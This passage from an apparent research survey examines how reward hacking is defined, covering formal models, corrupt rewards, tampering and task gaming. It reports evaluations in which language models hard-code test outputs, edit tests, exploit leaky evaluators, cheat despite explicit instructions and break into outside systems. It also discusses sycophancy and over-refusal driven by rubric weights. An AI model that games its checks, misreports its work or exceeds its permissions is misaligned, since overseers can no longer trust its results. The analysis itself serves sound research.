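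They also prove that if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. This happens because the best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies the base probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). Since V and X are independent, e^(X/β) does not affect the distribution of V, while e^(V/β) shifts it upwards.

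Independence is a strong assumption, and without it, light tails do not guarantee that the average V grows without limit as selection on the proxy gets stronger. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores come almost entirely from answers with a mediocre V, because only those have errors. The average V among the selected answers tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because a higher V within that range still helps an answer reach a high score. Their conclusion still holds, because the average stays bounded.

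Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. Scores for text written by a language model looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1 percent of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only 0.026. They therefore suggest that the decline Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that depend on the true reward, though they could not rule out heavy tails in those models or in strings they did not search. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, have since found that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can produce gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scores above answers from GPT-5.

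A KL penalty reduces exploitation in practice but does not reliably prevent it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured how often language models gamed the tests on programming tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 3.8 percent before reinforcement learning to 56.9 percent after it without a KL penalty, and to 43.7 percent with one. The share of problems solved on held-out tests also rose, from 31.6 percent to 37.1 percent without the penalty and 34.8 percent with it. Beigi and colleagues define reward hacking as optimisation that raises the proxy reward while lowering people's true preference. If success on the held-out tests represented that preference, this training would not count as reward hacking.

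### Corrupt rewards

Over-optimisation describes what happens to the true reward, but not where the proxy's errors come from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) builds the errors into the environment. In its corrupt-reward Markov decision process, a sensory error or a software bug may cause the agent to observe a reward higher or lower than the true one. Hacking in this setting means collecting a high observed reward where the true reward is low.

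The agent learns only from what it observes, so more experience of the same kind may not help. Suppose 20 states each have an observed reward of at least 0.9, and one of them has an observed reward of 1. At most one of the 20 is corrupt, and if one is, its true reward is 0. If the state with an observed reward of 1 is the corrupt one, an agent that maximises observed reward will stay there and get a true reward of 0. An agent that picks one of the 20 at random gets an average true reward of at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

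Everitt and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning does badly in such environments, even under strong simplifying assumptions. Using randomness to limit the agent's optimisation helps somewhat under some assumptions. Richer data can help more. For example, an agent that also learns from human behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning, can sometimes completely overcome systematic sensory errors. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) prove in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* that an agent can also solve the problem when the corruption is sufficiently "spiky", which roughly means that false rewards stand out from those of nearby states. Their algorithm found the corrupt states in two simple gridworlds.

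### Where tampering begins

A corrupt-reward process is a pair of reward functions, the true reward and the observed reward (the proxy), that disagree in some states. This definition covers both an agent that rewires its sensor and an agent that finds a place where the sensor was always wrong. Researchers often discuss corrupt rewards together with reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward signal, but only the first agent does this. The second exploits a reward that was already flawed.

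One can try to distinguish tampering from over-optimisation by asking whether the agent's actions changed the reward function, but the answer depends on how one describes the environment. Suppose a program gives an agent 1 point for finished work, and the agent edits the program to give 100 points for anything. If the state describes only the work, the agent has changed the reward function and so has tampered with it. If the state also includes the program's text, the reward function has always given 1 point for finished work under the original text and 100 points for anything under the edited text. The agent has then found a high-scoring state of a badly designed reward function. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour and the same rewards.

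A definition of tampering therefore has to specify which parts of the world belong to the reward process and which changes to them are legitimate. This is easy for a file that contains the scoring program and much harder for a camera or a person. The robot hand that blocked the judges' view left the camera and the training software untouched. It tampered with the reward process if that process includes the judges' view of the object, but only exploited a weakness if the process begins when a judge presses a button. If human raters are part of the process, a chatbot that persuades them to lower their standards has tampered with it, but one that flatters raters who already like flattery may not have.

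The same problem arises with programming tasks. A model can hard-code outputs that pass the visible tests, or edit the tests to change what they check. Beigi and colleagues count both in a single rate of gaming. The two need different remedies, because read-only test files prevent editing but not hard-coding, while hidden tests reveal hard-coded outputs but may be just as easy to edit.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, distinguish two regimes by whether the agent reduces what the evaluation can detect. In the one they call the Goodhart regime, the agent shifts effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation rewards. In the Campbell regime, it also makes the evaluation less effective by producing work that is harder to assess, without necessarily touching the evaluator's code. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents switch to the Campbell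 regime once they are capable enough. The distinction is also blurred, because they expect more capable agents to produce more complex work, which is harder to assess even if the agent never aims at that effect.

### What the proxy leaves out

A reward signal can work perfectly and still leave out features that matter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a proxy that depends on only some of the features that matter to the true reward. According to Gao and colleagues' summary of the theorem, optimising such a proxy can, under certain conditions, lead to an unlimited loss of utility, whatever the optimisation method. On this account, reward hacking means giving up omitted features to gain more of the included ones.

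For example, a robot might spend a fraction a of its time cleaning and the rest maintaining itself. The true reward is log a + log(1 − a), but the proxy is log a because the designer forgot about maintenance. The true reward is −1.83 at a starting value of a = 0.2. Training on the proxy increases a, which raises the true reward to −1.39 at a = 0.5 but then lowers it to −4.62 at a = 0.99, and it falls without limit as a approaches 1.

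The loss depends on cleaning and maintenance competing for the same time, and on the last bit of maintenance being extremely valuable. If the true reward were √a + √(1 − a) instead, neglecting maintenance completely would lower it only from its maximum of 1.41 to 1.

Amodei and colleagues treated the broken vase as a side effect, but under this account it is reward hacking if going round the vase would have taken longer.

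### Neglect as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang claim to show that neglect is unavoidable for any optimised agent. In their model, work has N qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and its true value is Σ wᵢqᵢ, where every weight wᵢ is positive. The agent divides a limited budget of effort among them. Effort eᵢ produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The evaluation covers only the first K qualities, with K < N, and gives each a positive reward weight rᵢ. The agent then acts as if it were maximising Σ w̃ᵢgᵢ(eᵢ), with the effective weights

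w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for the qualities that the evaluation covers,

w̃ᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ for the others.

The number λ, strictly between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives behaviour rather than the true objective. The main proposition is that the agent puts less than the ideal effort into every quality the evaluation omits, so its work is worth less than the ideal.

The proof compares the ratios w̃ᵢ/wᵢ. The ratio is 1 − λ for an omitted quality and higher for a covered one, because rᵢ is positive. The proof assumes that both the agent's allocation and the ideal one give some effort to every quality. Within each allocation, the weighted return on the last unit of effort is then the same for every quality, at μ* for the agent's and μ for the ideal. If the agent gave an omitted quality at least the ideal effort, diminishing returns would imply that μ* is at most (1 − λ)μ. The agent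 would then also have to give every other omitted quality at least the ideal effort, and every covered quality more than the ideal. That would exceed the budget, so the agent must give every omitted quality less than the ideal effort.

The assumption that every quality receives some effort is necessary, although Wang and Huang suggest that the result holds without it. If one quality is so valuable that all effort goes to it in both the agent's allocation and the ideal one, the two are the same and the agent loses nothing.

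A bigger limitation is that λ must be positive. If λ = 0, the effective weights equal the true weights and the agent behaves ideally, however little the evaluation covers. Like Nayebi's claim that reward hacking is inevitable, this one depends on a premise about what drives behaviour. Wang and Huang reply that training would be pointless if agents did not respond to evaluation. But an agent can learn from an evaluation without ending up neglecting what it omits, much as a student can learn from an exam and later care about more than the exam covered. Whether training produces such agents is an empirical question, but requiring λ > 0 excludes them by assumption.

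Their proposed method for measuring λ, which compares the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, makes this harder to settle. A chatbot that has learned to flatter people may do so whether or not anyone is scoring it. Its λ would then be zero by this test, even if it had learned to flatter from a flawed reward model.

Inevitability also doesn't imply serious harm. Suppose two qualities are equally important, the evaluation covers one with r = 1, and the amount of each quality produced is the square root of the effort spent on it. The effort spent on each is then proportional to the square of its effective weight. At λ = 0.9, the omitted quality gets 1 percent of the effort, and the work loses 23 percent of its value. At λ = 0.01, the omitted quality gets 49.5 percent of the effort, and the loss is about a thousandth of 1 percent.

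Wang and Huang also argue that a single overall score cannot solve the problem, because it compresses many qualities into one number. But the true value in their model is also a single number, and an agent that maximised it would behave ideally. Their proof requires the evaluation to give some qualities no weight, and a single score can give weight to all of them.

### Errors in the distortion index

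Wang and Huang define a distortion index Dᵢ = w̃ᵢ/wᵢ to predict which qualities an agent will favour. Corollary 1(b) states incorrectly that if all qualities have the same production function, a covered quality with an index above 1 receives more effort than the ideal. A counterexample has three equally important qualities, with true weights (1, 1, 1), and an evaluation that covers the first two with weights 1.2 and 19.5. With λ = 1/2, the effective weights are (1.1, 10.25, 0.5). Under square-root production, the shares of effort are as follows.

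| Quality | Index | Ideal share | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1 | 33.3% | 1.1% |
| Second | 10.25 | 33.3% | 98.6% |
| Third (omitted) | 0.5 | 33.3% | 0.2% |

The first quality has an index above 1, but it receives about 1 percent of the effort instead of a third. The corollary does not account for the budget. The evaluation makes the first quality slightly more attractive and the second far more attractive, so effort shifts to the second from both of the others. The correct condition is that Dᵢ exceeds μ*/μ, the ratio of the two returns on the last unit of effort. In this example, the ratio is about 5.96, and only the second quality's index exceeds it.

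Corollary 1(c), that a covered quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort, fails for the same reason. If the evaluation covers only the first quality, with r = 0.8, the effective weights are (0.9, 0.5, 0.5). The first quality then receives 62 percent of the effort, even though its index is 0.9.

The index is still partly useful, because the quality with the highest index always gets more than its ideal share when every quality receives some effort. Wang and Huang attribute sycophancy to reward models overvaluing user satisfaction relative to accuracy. The index still predicts sycophancy if satisfaction has the highest index, but an index above 1 is not enough.

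A similar problem affects their claim that giving agents more tools makes hacking worse without bound. They assume that the number of qualities grows with the number of pairs of tools and that the evaluation budget grows more slowly, so the evaluation covers a shrinking share of what matters. They then cite the main proposition to infer that distortion must grow as coverage shrinks, but the proposition does not establish this. Suppose all qualities are equally important, r = 1 for each covered one, λ = 1/2 and production again follows the square root. The work then loses 5.1 percent of its value when the evaluation covers half of the qualities, but only 0.5 percent when it covers 1 in 100, because an evaluation that covers almost nothing diverts little effort from the rest.

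## What the term means when language models cheat

Most formal definitions of reward hacking concern a policy and the proxy reward it was trained to maximise. When language models began to cheat on tasks that people gave them in words, researchers called this reward hacking too, even when the model received no reward for it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a case in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already stored, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. METR follows common usage and applies the term to any way of cheating on a task, but it notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in these evaluations. METR takes the cheating as evidence that o3 had learned to cheat for reward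 during training.

Without that inference, the case falls outside some of the formal definitions. Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as reward hacking only if it was optimised for the proxy in question, and nobody had optimised o3 for METR's scores.

### Two phenomena with one name

The post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two meanings of the term. One is misspecified-reward exploitation, in which a model learns during training to score highly on its reward through a strategy the developers would have preferred not to reward. One cannot diagnose it from behaviour alone, because it depends on the model, the training reward and the true reward together.

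Task gaming is when a model cheats on a task given in its instructions, regardless of what its training rewarded. The proxy is a measure the model knows about, such as a set of test cases, and the true aim is what the user wants. In one example, a user asks for a haiku about nature and says it will be scored on syllables and the number of nature words, and the model writes a first line that repeats the word "tree" five times.

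Misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming often coincide. A model that edits its tests during training, and earns reward for passing them, does both. But sycophancy can be the first without the second. If a reward model learned from people's preferences favours flattery more than the developers intended, training will reinforce flattery. A user who then asks the model for an opinion on a business plan has not set a test it could cheat on. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a stranger case. OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it learned to mention them, and the habit spread when OpenAI used their answers to train further models.

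Even a complete record of training is not enough to recognise this kind of failure without some knowledge of the true reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this for training on verifiable rewards. Training depends only on the verifier's labels, so the record of prompts, answers and labels would be the same whichever of the accepted answers were really correct. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids the problem by using tasks whose true reward is known exactly. One of its verifiers checked only whether the features cited in an explanation were enough to settle a decision. Late in training, a model cited eight features where three would have been enough, and the verifier could not detect the excess.

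### Cheating learned from honest answers

Task gaming can also arise when training never rewards cheating. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the function had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. Passing every test required a special case for that input, and the researchers counted any such special case as a hack.

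The experiment had three steps:

1. They generated solutions under a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request. It told the model to pass the tests even if that took special-casing, and that otherwise it would get no reward. Under this prompt, 28 percent of solutions were hacks.
2. They sampled ten solutions at a time to find honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks with the help of a judge model. Reading through the data by hand, they caught two or three more that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest solutions.
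3. They trained the model on these solutions, including the reasoning that preceded the code, but deleted the system prompt that had encouraged hacking.

On new problems from the same source, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the baseline. Training on honest solutions with the system prompt left in place reduced hacking.

The model's reasoning probably explains this. According to *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the model mentioned the test cases in 50 percent of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent and noted that one was wrong in 20 percent. In the smallest-number problem, it considered adding a condition to satisfy the faulty test, then wrote the correct function anyway. Training with the system prompt removed taught the model to consider such workarounds without being told to.

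The researchers also considered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text that doesn't visibly express it. This effect should not carry over to a different base model, so they trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot before the training. But in every case, deleting the system prompt led to more hacking than leaving it in, so subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation.

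So far, the evidence comes only from one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. They also did not train a model on the code without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation directly.

Training made the model write more hacks, even though the selection of training data rejected every hack it was applied to. Writing more hacks would have lowered the model's score by the standard used in training, so the result is not misspecified-reward exploitation. The selection was arguably still misspecified, because its labels were perfect only for the code, and a true reward that also scored the reasoning would have given lower scores to traces that planned a workaround.

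### Where researchers draw the line

Experimenters need a rule for counting hacks, and their rules differ. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, use a formula. They run each submitted program s through two evaluators. The leaky one is a standard testing tool that a program can manipulate, and the strict one calls the function directly and compares its output with the expected answer. A detector D also searches the code for three known tricks: ending the tests early with a signal of success, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and adding a settings file that reports failures as passes. A submission is a confirmed hack if and only if

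D(s) ≠ ∅, E_leaky(s) = 1 and E_strict(s) = 0.

In words, the code contains at least one of the tricks, passes the leaky evaluator and fails the strict one. Each condition covers a weakness in the others, because code that contains a trick may never run it, and code may fail the strict evaluator for an unrelated reason.

The rule is exact and a computer can check it, but it doesn't cover hard-coded answers. Both evaluators use the same test inputs, so a program that lists the expected outputs passes both. Hu and colleagues report that the strict passes of the Qwen models they trained came mainly from hard-coding. The perfect-labels study did count special-casing a test input as a hack.

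Other researchers use a judge model to identify reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) define reward hacking as exploiting flaws in an environment to get high reward without fulfilling the human intent behind it. Their judge receives descriptions of the environment and of reward hacking in general, but no information about the particular loophole, and scores each response from 0 to 10. They set the cut-off so that the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of honest responses on a validation set. A different cut-off would change how many responses count as hacks, even if the behaviour stayed the same. METR's 2025 prompt instead told its judge to estimate the probability that the agent was cheating intentionally, whereas Hu and colleagues' formula does not take intention into account.

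The judge can also supply the training reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, review methods that score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written in ordinary language. They define linguistic reward hacking as satisfying the literal wording of a rubric while violating its intended meaning, and list three types:

- verbosity exploitation, where the model writes long answers with little substance because the rubric asks for completeness;
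- criterion bleeding, where it satisfies one criterion at the expense of another, for instance by refusing harmless requests to score well on safety;
- surface pattern matching, where it repeats the rubric's keywords, such as a statement that it has ensured safety, without doing the work.

Shan and Shao describe linguistic reward hacking as a synthesis of existing literature, not an established finding. They contrast it with "numerical" reward hacking, but the contrast is weaker than it seems because these methods usually combine the criteria into a weighted sum that training maximises. Criterion bleeding can also occur without a gap in meaning. If a refusal scores 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and safety has a weight of 0.8, refusing earns 0.8 even when the judge applies both criteria correctly, so the fault is in the weights. Linguistic reward hacking in training is misspecified-reward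 exploitation with a proxy made of words, and it is also task gaming if the model can see the rubric.

Some researchers compare the gain in reward with the gain in true performance. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained to answer questions about charts received a reward that depended only on the format of its answers. Its reward rose by a factor of 4.7 and its accuracy by a factor of 1.1. The paper treats this as partial misalignment between reward and task, though it would not be reward hacking under a definition that requires true performance to fall.

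### Gridworlds with a hidden score

Simulated environments allow a cleaner comparison. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted nine small gridworlds, originally built to study safety in reinforcement learning, for language models to play as text. In five of them, the observed reward differs from a hidden reward representing what the designer wanted. In one, a shortcut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present. In a grid version of the boat race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the aim is to complete laps.

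The researchers first tested four models without training them on the environments, then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on the observed reward. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Environment | Model | Trained on observed reward | Observed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | GPT-5-mini | No | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato watering | GPT-5-mini | No | 13.3 | 3.4 |
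| Boat race | GPT-5-mini | No | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Absent supervisor | Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat race | Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | about 22 | about 0 |

The trained models are clear cases of misspecified-reward exploitation. Before training, the Qwen2.5 models performed poorly and had no comparable gap between the two rewards. Afterwards, those in the boat race moved back and forth over a single arrow tile and never completed a lap. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration, since the models were competent enough to find the nearest reward at once and so never tried the alternative. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this but did not prevent it, and assigning credit to individual steps made no difference.

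The right name for the results without training is less clear. The prompts described the grid, the agent and the available actions, but not the aim or the rewards. The models had not trained on the observed reward, and nobody had given them a task to cheat on, so strictly speaking neither term applies. Çağatan and Zhao call it specification gaming. To check whether the missing instructions were to blame, they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden reward in the boat race rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the Thinking version's 48.4 with no stated aim. They conclude that unclear prompts are not the main cause. Yet that one instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models. The Instruct model's observed reward was also only 6.8 at that point, and a model that does poorly on both rewards looks more confused than exploitative.

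Good scores can mislead in the same way. In an environment that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden reward because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

### When the user asks for the hack

The definitions also differ on hacks that somebody requested. A model that special-cases a test because the user told it to is following the user's intention, so this is not task gaming. By that standard, the 28 percent of hacks in the first step of the perfect-labels study were obedience. Whether a hack counts as misspecified-reward exploitation depends much less on the user's request than on whether the developers wanted their reward function to favour such code. Hu and colleagues' formula does not include instructions, so it counts requested and forbidden hacks alike.

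During training, Hu and colleagues described the three tricks to four models under five system prompts, which ranged from requesting hacks to prohibiting them. In all four models, the pass rate on the leaky evaluator rose while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Prohibitions delayed hacking and made it rarer but did not stop it. Under prompts that opposed hacking, the models often left the trick out of their reasoning or presented it as legitimate. One model could still identify the tricks as reward hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking.

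METR tested o3 with different instructions on a task that asked it to speed up a training program. METR ran the model 20 times with each prompt and counted how often its first response described a plan to hack. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
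| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

These differences are too small to rank the prompts. If the true rate were always 80 percent, 20 runs would give 16 hacks on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. The observed counts run from 14 to 19. The table does show that o3 often hacked against explicit instructions, which rules out the explanation that it misunderstood how much freedom it had.

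Permission to hack can matter more in training than in testing. Rogero describes work at Anthropic in which models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive and to sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable reduced the spread from hacking to other bad behaviour. This technique, called inoculation prompting, has known gaps, and researchers do not fully understand why it works. The perfect-labels experiment did roughly the reverse. Researchers removed an instruction to hack, and training on honest answers taught the model to hack. In both cases, what the model learns from an answer depends on the instruction that accompanies it. A definition based only on rewards and outcomes cannot account for this.

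### METR's counts of cheating

METR reported in 2025 that o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in at least 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder and the supporting software differed. When asked ten times whether its plan for the graphics-processor task matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. Human testers could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

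These rates depend partly on how METR looked for hacks. For RE-Bench, its staff inspected unusually high scores, which misses failed attempts. For HCAST, where scores have a ceiling, a second model acted as a judge, reading the transcripts and flagging suspicious ones for people to review. METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Together they found five hacks. The high-score method found three and the judge model found four, with two found by both. Nobody knows how many hacks both methods missed.

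Some cases were hard to classify even by hand. In one task, o3 often tried to read the answers to programming problems from a place where there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but conceded that it may not really be cheating. METR excluded another task, in which models used forbidden operations and often scored very well, because the models might have forgotten the rule.

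In 2026, METR found that cheating was more common on hard tasks. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR wrote that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of attempts at one programming task. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post about this evaluation.

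The measured ability of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was scored. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into outside systems during an evaluation, and METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how they were scored.

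Differences in what researchers count as hacking may also explain why they disagree about whether more capable models hack more. Rogero cites a report by the software company Cursor, which found that more capable models generally do, except for GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench gave a similar result, except for Claude models, while SpecBench gave the opposite result. On one benchmark, Cursor's auditor model classified 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions as cases where it retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Whether that is cheating depends on whether the task allowed the model to look things up, as programmers at work usually can.

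### One word or two

The case for a single term is that in both phenomena a system exploits a proxy and fails to do what people wanted. The two also often share a cause. METR's evaluations probably resemble the environments where developers train models to get high scores, so a habit that training rewarded could easily carry over. Some writers use the term even more broadly. Rogero applies it to an image classifier that learned to recognise which hospital a chest scan came from, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* groups tests of cheating with scenarios about shutting a model down.

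But a single term makes it easy to infer the cause from the behaviour. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* notes that people may see a model cheat and conclude that a faulty training reward taught it to. METR draws this conclusion about o3 in a footnote. The conclusion is plausible, but the perfect-labels study shows that cheating alone does not establish it. The post also mentions other possible causes. For example, a model may learn persistence from well-designed training, and that persistence may later turn into cheating on tasks it cannot solve.

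The cause matters because different causes call for different remedies and pose different dangers. If a faulty reward taught the model to cheat, developers can repair the scoring program, as METR recommends. If the cheating came from somewhere else, better scoring may not be enough, and the post suggests training models to try less hard to appear successful and to admit failure more readily. A model that games tasks subtly could do poor alignment research while seeming to succeed, a worry that METR shares. A faulty reward could teach a model to deceive people or seek power without any cheating on tasks that would reveal the problem.

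The post therefore proposes keeping "reward hacking" for exploiting a misspecified reward, which is closer to the formal definitions, and calling the other behaviour "task gaming". This distinction seems right for claims about causes or remedies. A count of cheating in an evaluation, like METR's, supports only a claim about task gaming until someone examines how the model was trained.

The distinction would nearly disappear for a reward seeker, a model that cares about reward itself and works out how training assigns it. Such a model would treat high reward as its task and cheat at it. The post says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody had yet observed one. Newer evidence makes this less certain. Rogero describes a July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that gave o3 conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward. The model strongly favoured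 the grading program, and this preference grew as training went on. This doesn't show that o3 values reward for its own sake, but it suggests that training can push a model in that direction.

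## Cases on which the definitions disagree

Distinguishing misspecified-reward exploitation from task gaming settles what to call a model that cheats on a test it never trained on. But the formal definitions also disagree about failures that clearly arose in training, and about some that are unrelated to a flawed reward. Five cases show most of the differences.

- Reversed reward: the proxy is the true reward with its sign reversed, and training on it lowers the true return.
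- Partial gain: an agent with a true return of 10 finds a loophole worth 12. An honest policy worth 20 was available, but it scores lower on the proxy.
- Hard-coded tests: a coding assistant writes a program that simply returns the expected answers to the tests it can see. Its training never rewarded this.
- Welcome shortcut: an agent exploits a gap in the rules in a way nobody expected, and the designers are pleased.
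- Botched training: the proxy is identical to the true reward, but training goes wrong and the policy ends up worse than the base policy.

In the table, the proxy for the hard-coded tests is the share of tests passed, and the true reward is the correctness of the program. For the welcome shortcut, the true reward is the designers' judgement once they have seen the result. The base policy is always the policy before training.

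| Case | Conflict of ranking | Worse than baseline | Over-optimisation | Misspecified-reward exploitation | Task gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Partial gain | Yes | No | Only if the true return passed 12 on the way | Yes | No |
| Hard-coded tests | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Welcome shortcut | Not because of this solution | No | No | No | No |
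| Botched training | No | Yes, read literally | No | No | No |

None of these cases counts as reward hacking under every definition. The definitions agree only that the welcome shortcut is not reward hacking, and they would disagree about that too if the true reward were what the designers had in mind beforehand.

### Why the verdicts differ

Reversing the sign of a reward function reverses every strict preference between policies. The original and reversed rewards are therefore a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues whenever two available policies differ in true return. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude this case by requiring a positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards. The exclusion fits Amodei and colleagues' 2016 description of solutions that are "valid in some literal sense" but miss the designer's intent, since an agent trained on a reversed reward exploits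 no loophole when it does the only thing the function rewards. But the cut-off at zero is sharp. Training on a proxy with a correlation of 0.01, which is barely better than noise, can count as reward hacking, while training on one with a correlation of −0.01 cannot.

In the partial gain, the proxy ranks the loophole above the honest policy and the true reward ranks them the other way round, so the pair is hackable. The baseline definition doesn't count this as reward hacking, because the loophole's true return of 12 is higher than the baseline's 10. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues would call the proxy misspecified, because the policy that is best for it earns less true return than the true optimum, 12 against 20. They say misspecification often leads to reward hacking, but they keep the two separate. This seems sensible, since most proxies would count as misspecified.

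Working definitions in research on coding agents disagree about whether hard-coding tests is reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines reward hacking as a policy earning the reward it was trained on without completing the intended task, which excludes our assistant. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gives its agents a written policy that defines reward hacking as any approach that gets a passing score without a correct, general solution. The written policy lists hard-coded outputs as an example and does not mention training, so our assistant violates it.

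Both definitions have trouble with a related behaviour, the main subject of *Coding or Cheating?*, in which an agent looks up the real fix for a bug instead of working it out. Developers usually build these tasks by copying a whole software project and resetting it to an earlier date, which can leave the later fix somewhere in the copy. The retrieved fix is correct and general, so it is not a hack under the first sentence of the written policy. But the next sentence prohibits any approach that would fail in a different evaluation environment, and looking up the fix fails wherever the fix is missing. *Coding or Cheating?* describes the real objective as a correct fix, which the agent delivers, so retrieval counts as a failure only if the true reward also depends on how the agent got its answer. For reasoning tasks, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a true reward that also checks that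 the process is complete and sound.

Dharna and colleagues describe a real example of a welcome shortcut. Researchers were looking for varied ways for a simulated humanoid to move, classified by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They removed the rule that ended a trial when the robot fell, and assumed that moving with almost no foot contact was impossible. The robot fell over at once and slid on its hips with its torso and hands in the air. This was a discovery for a project seeking variety, but a team that wanted the robot to walk would have called it a failure.

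Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, accept both attitudes. If the aim is to test a learning algorithm, they consider a loophole "a good sign", because the agent has found a new way to achieve the stated objective. If the aim is to get the intended outcome, they consider it a problem. They place Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in Go and which astonished expert players, at one end of a spectrum, and a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one at the other. The robot's reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. That conclusion seems too pessimistic for these examples, because AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win and Move 37 helped it win, whereas nobody wanted an upturned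 block. The conclusion is more convincing for the sliding humanoid, whose designers had no settled view until they saw the result.

Botched training counts as hacking only because Definition 4.2 of Laidlaw and colleagues does not explicitly require a high proxy return. Marklund and colleagues restate the definition and add that the policy must beat the base policy on the proxy. If the proxy and the true reward are identical, no policy can beat the base policy on one and fall below it on the other, so botched training no longer counts as hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues probably intended this condition, since their introduction describes a hacking policy as one that performs well on the proxy.

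### What a definition has to fix

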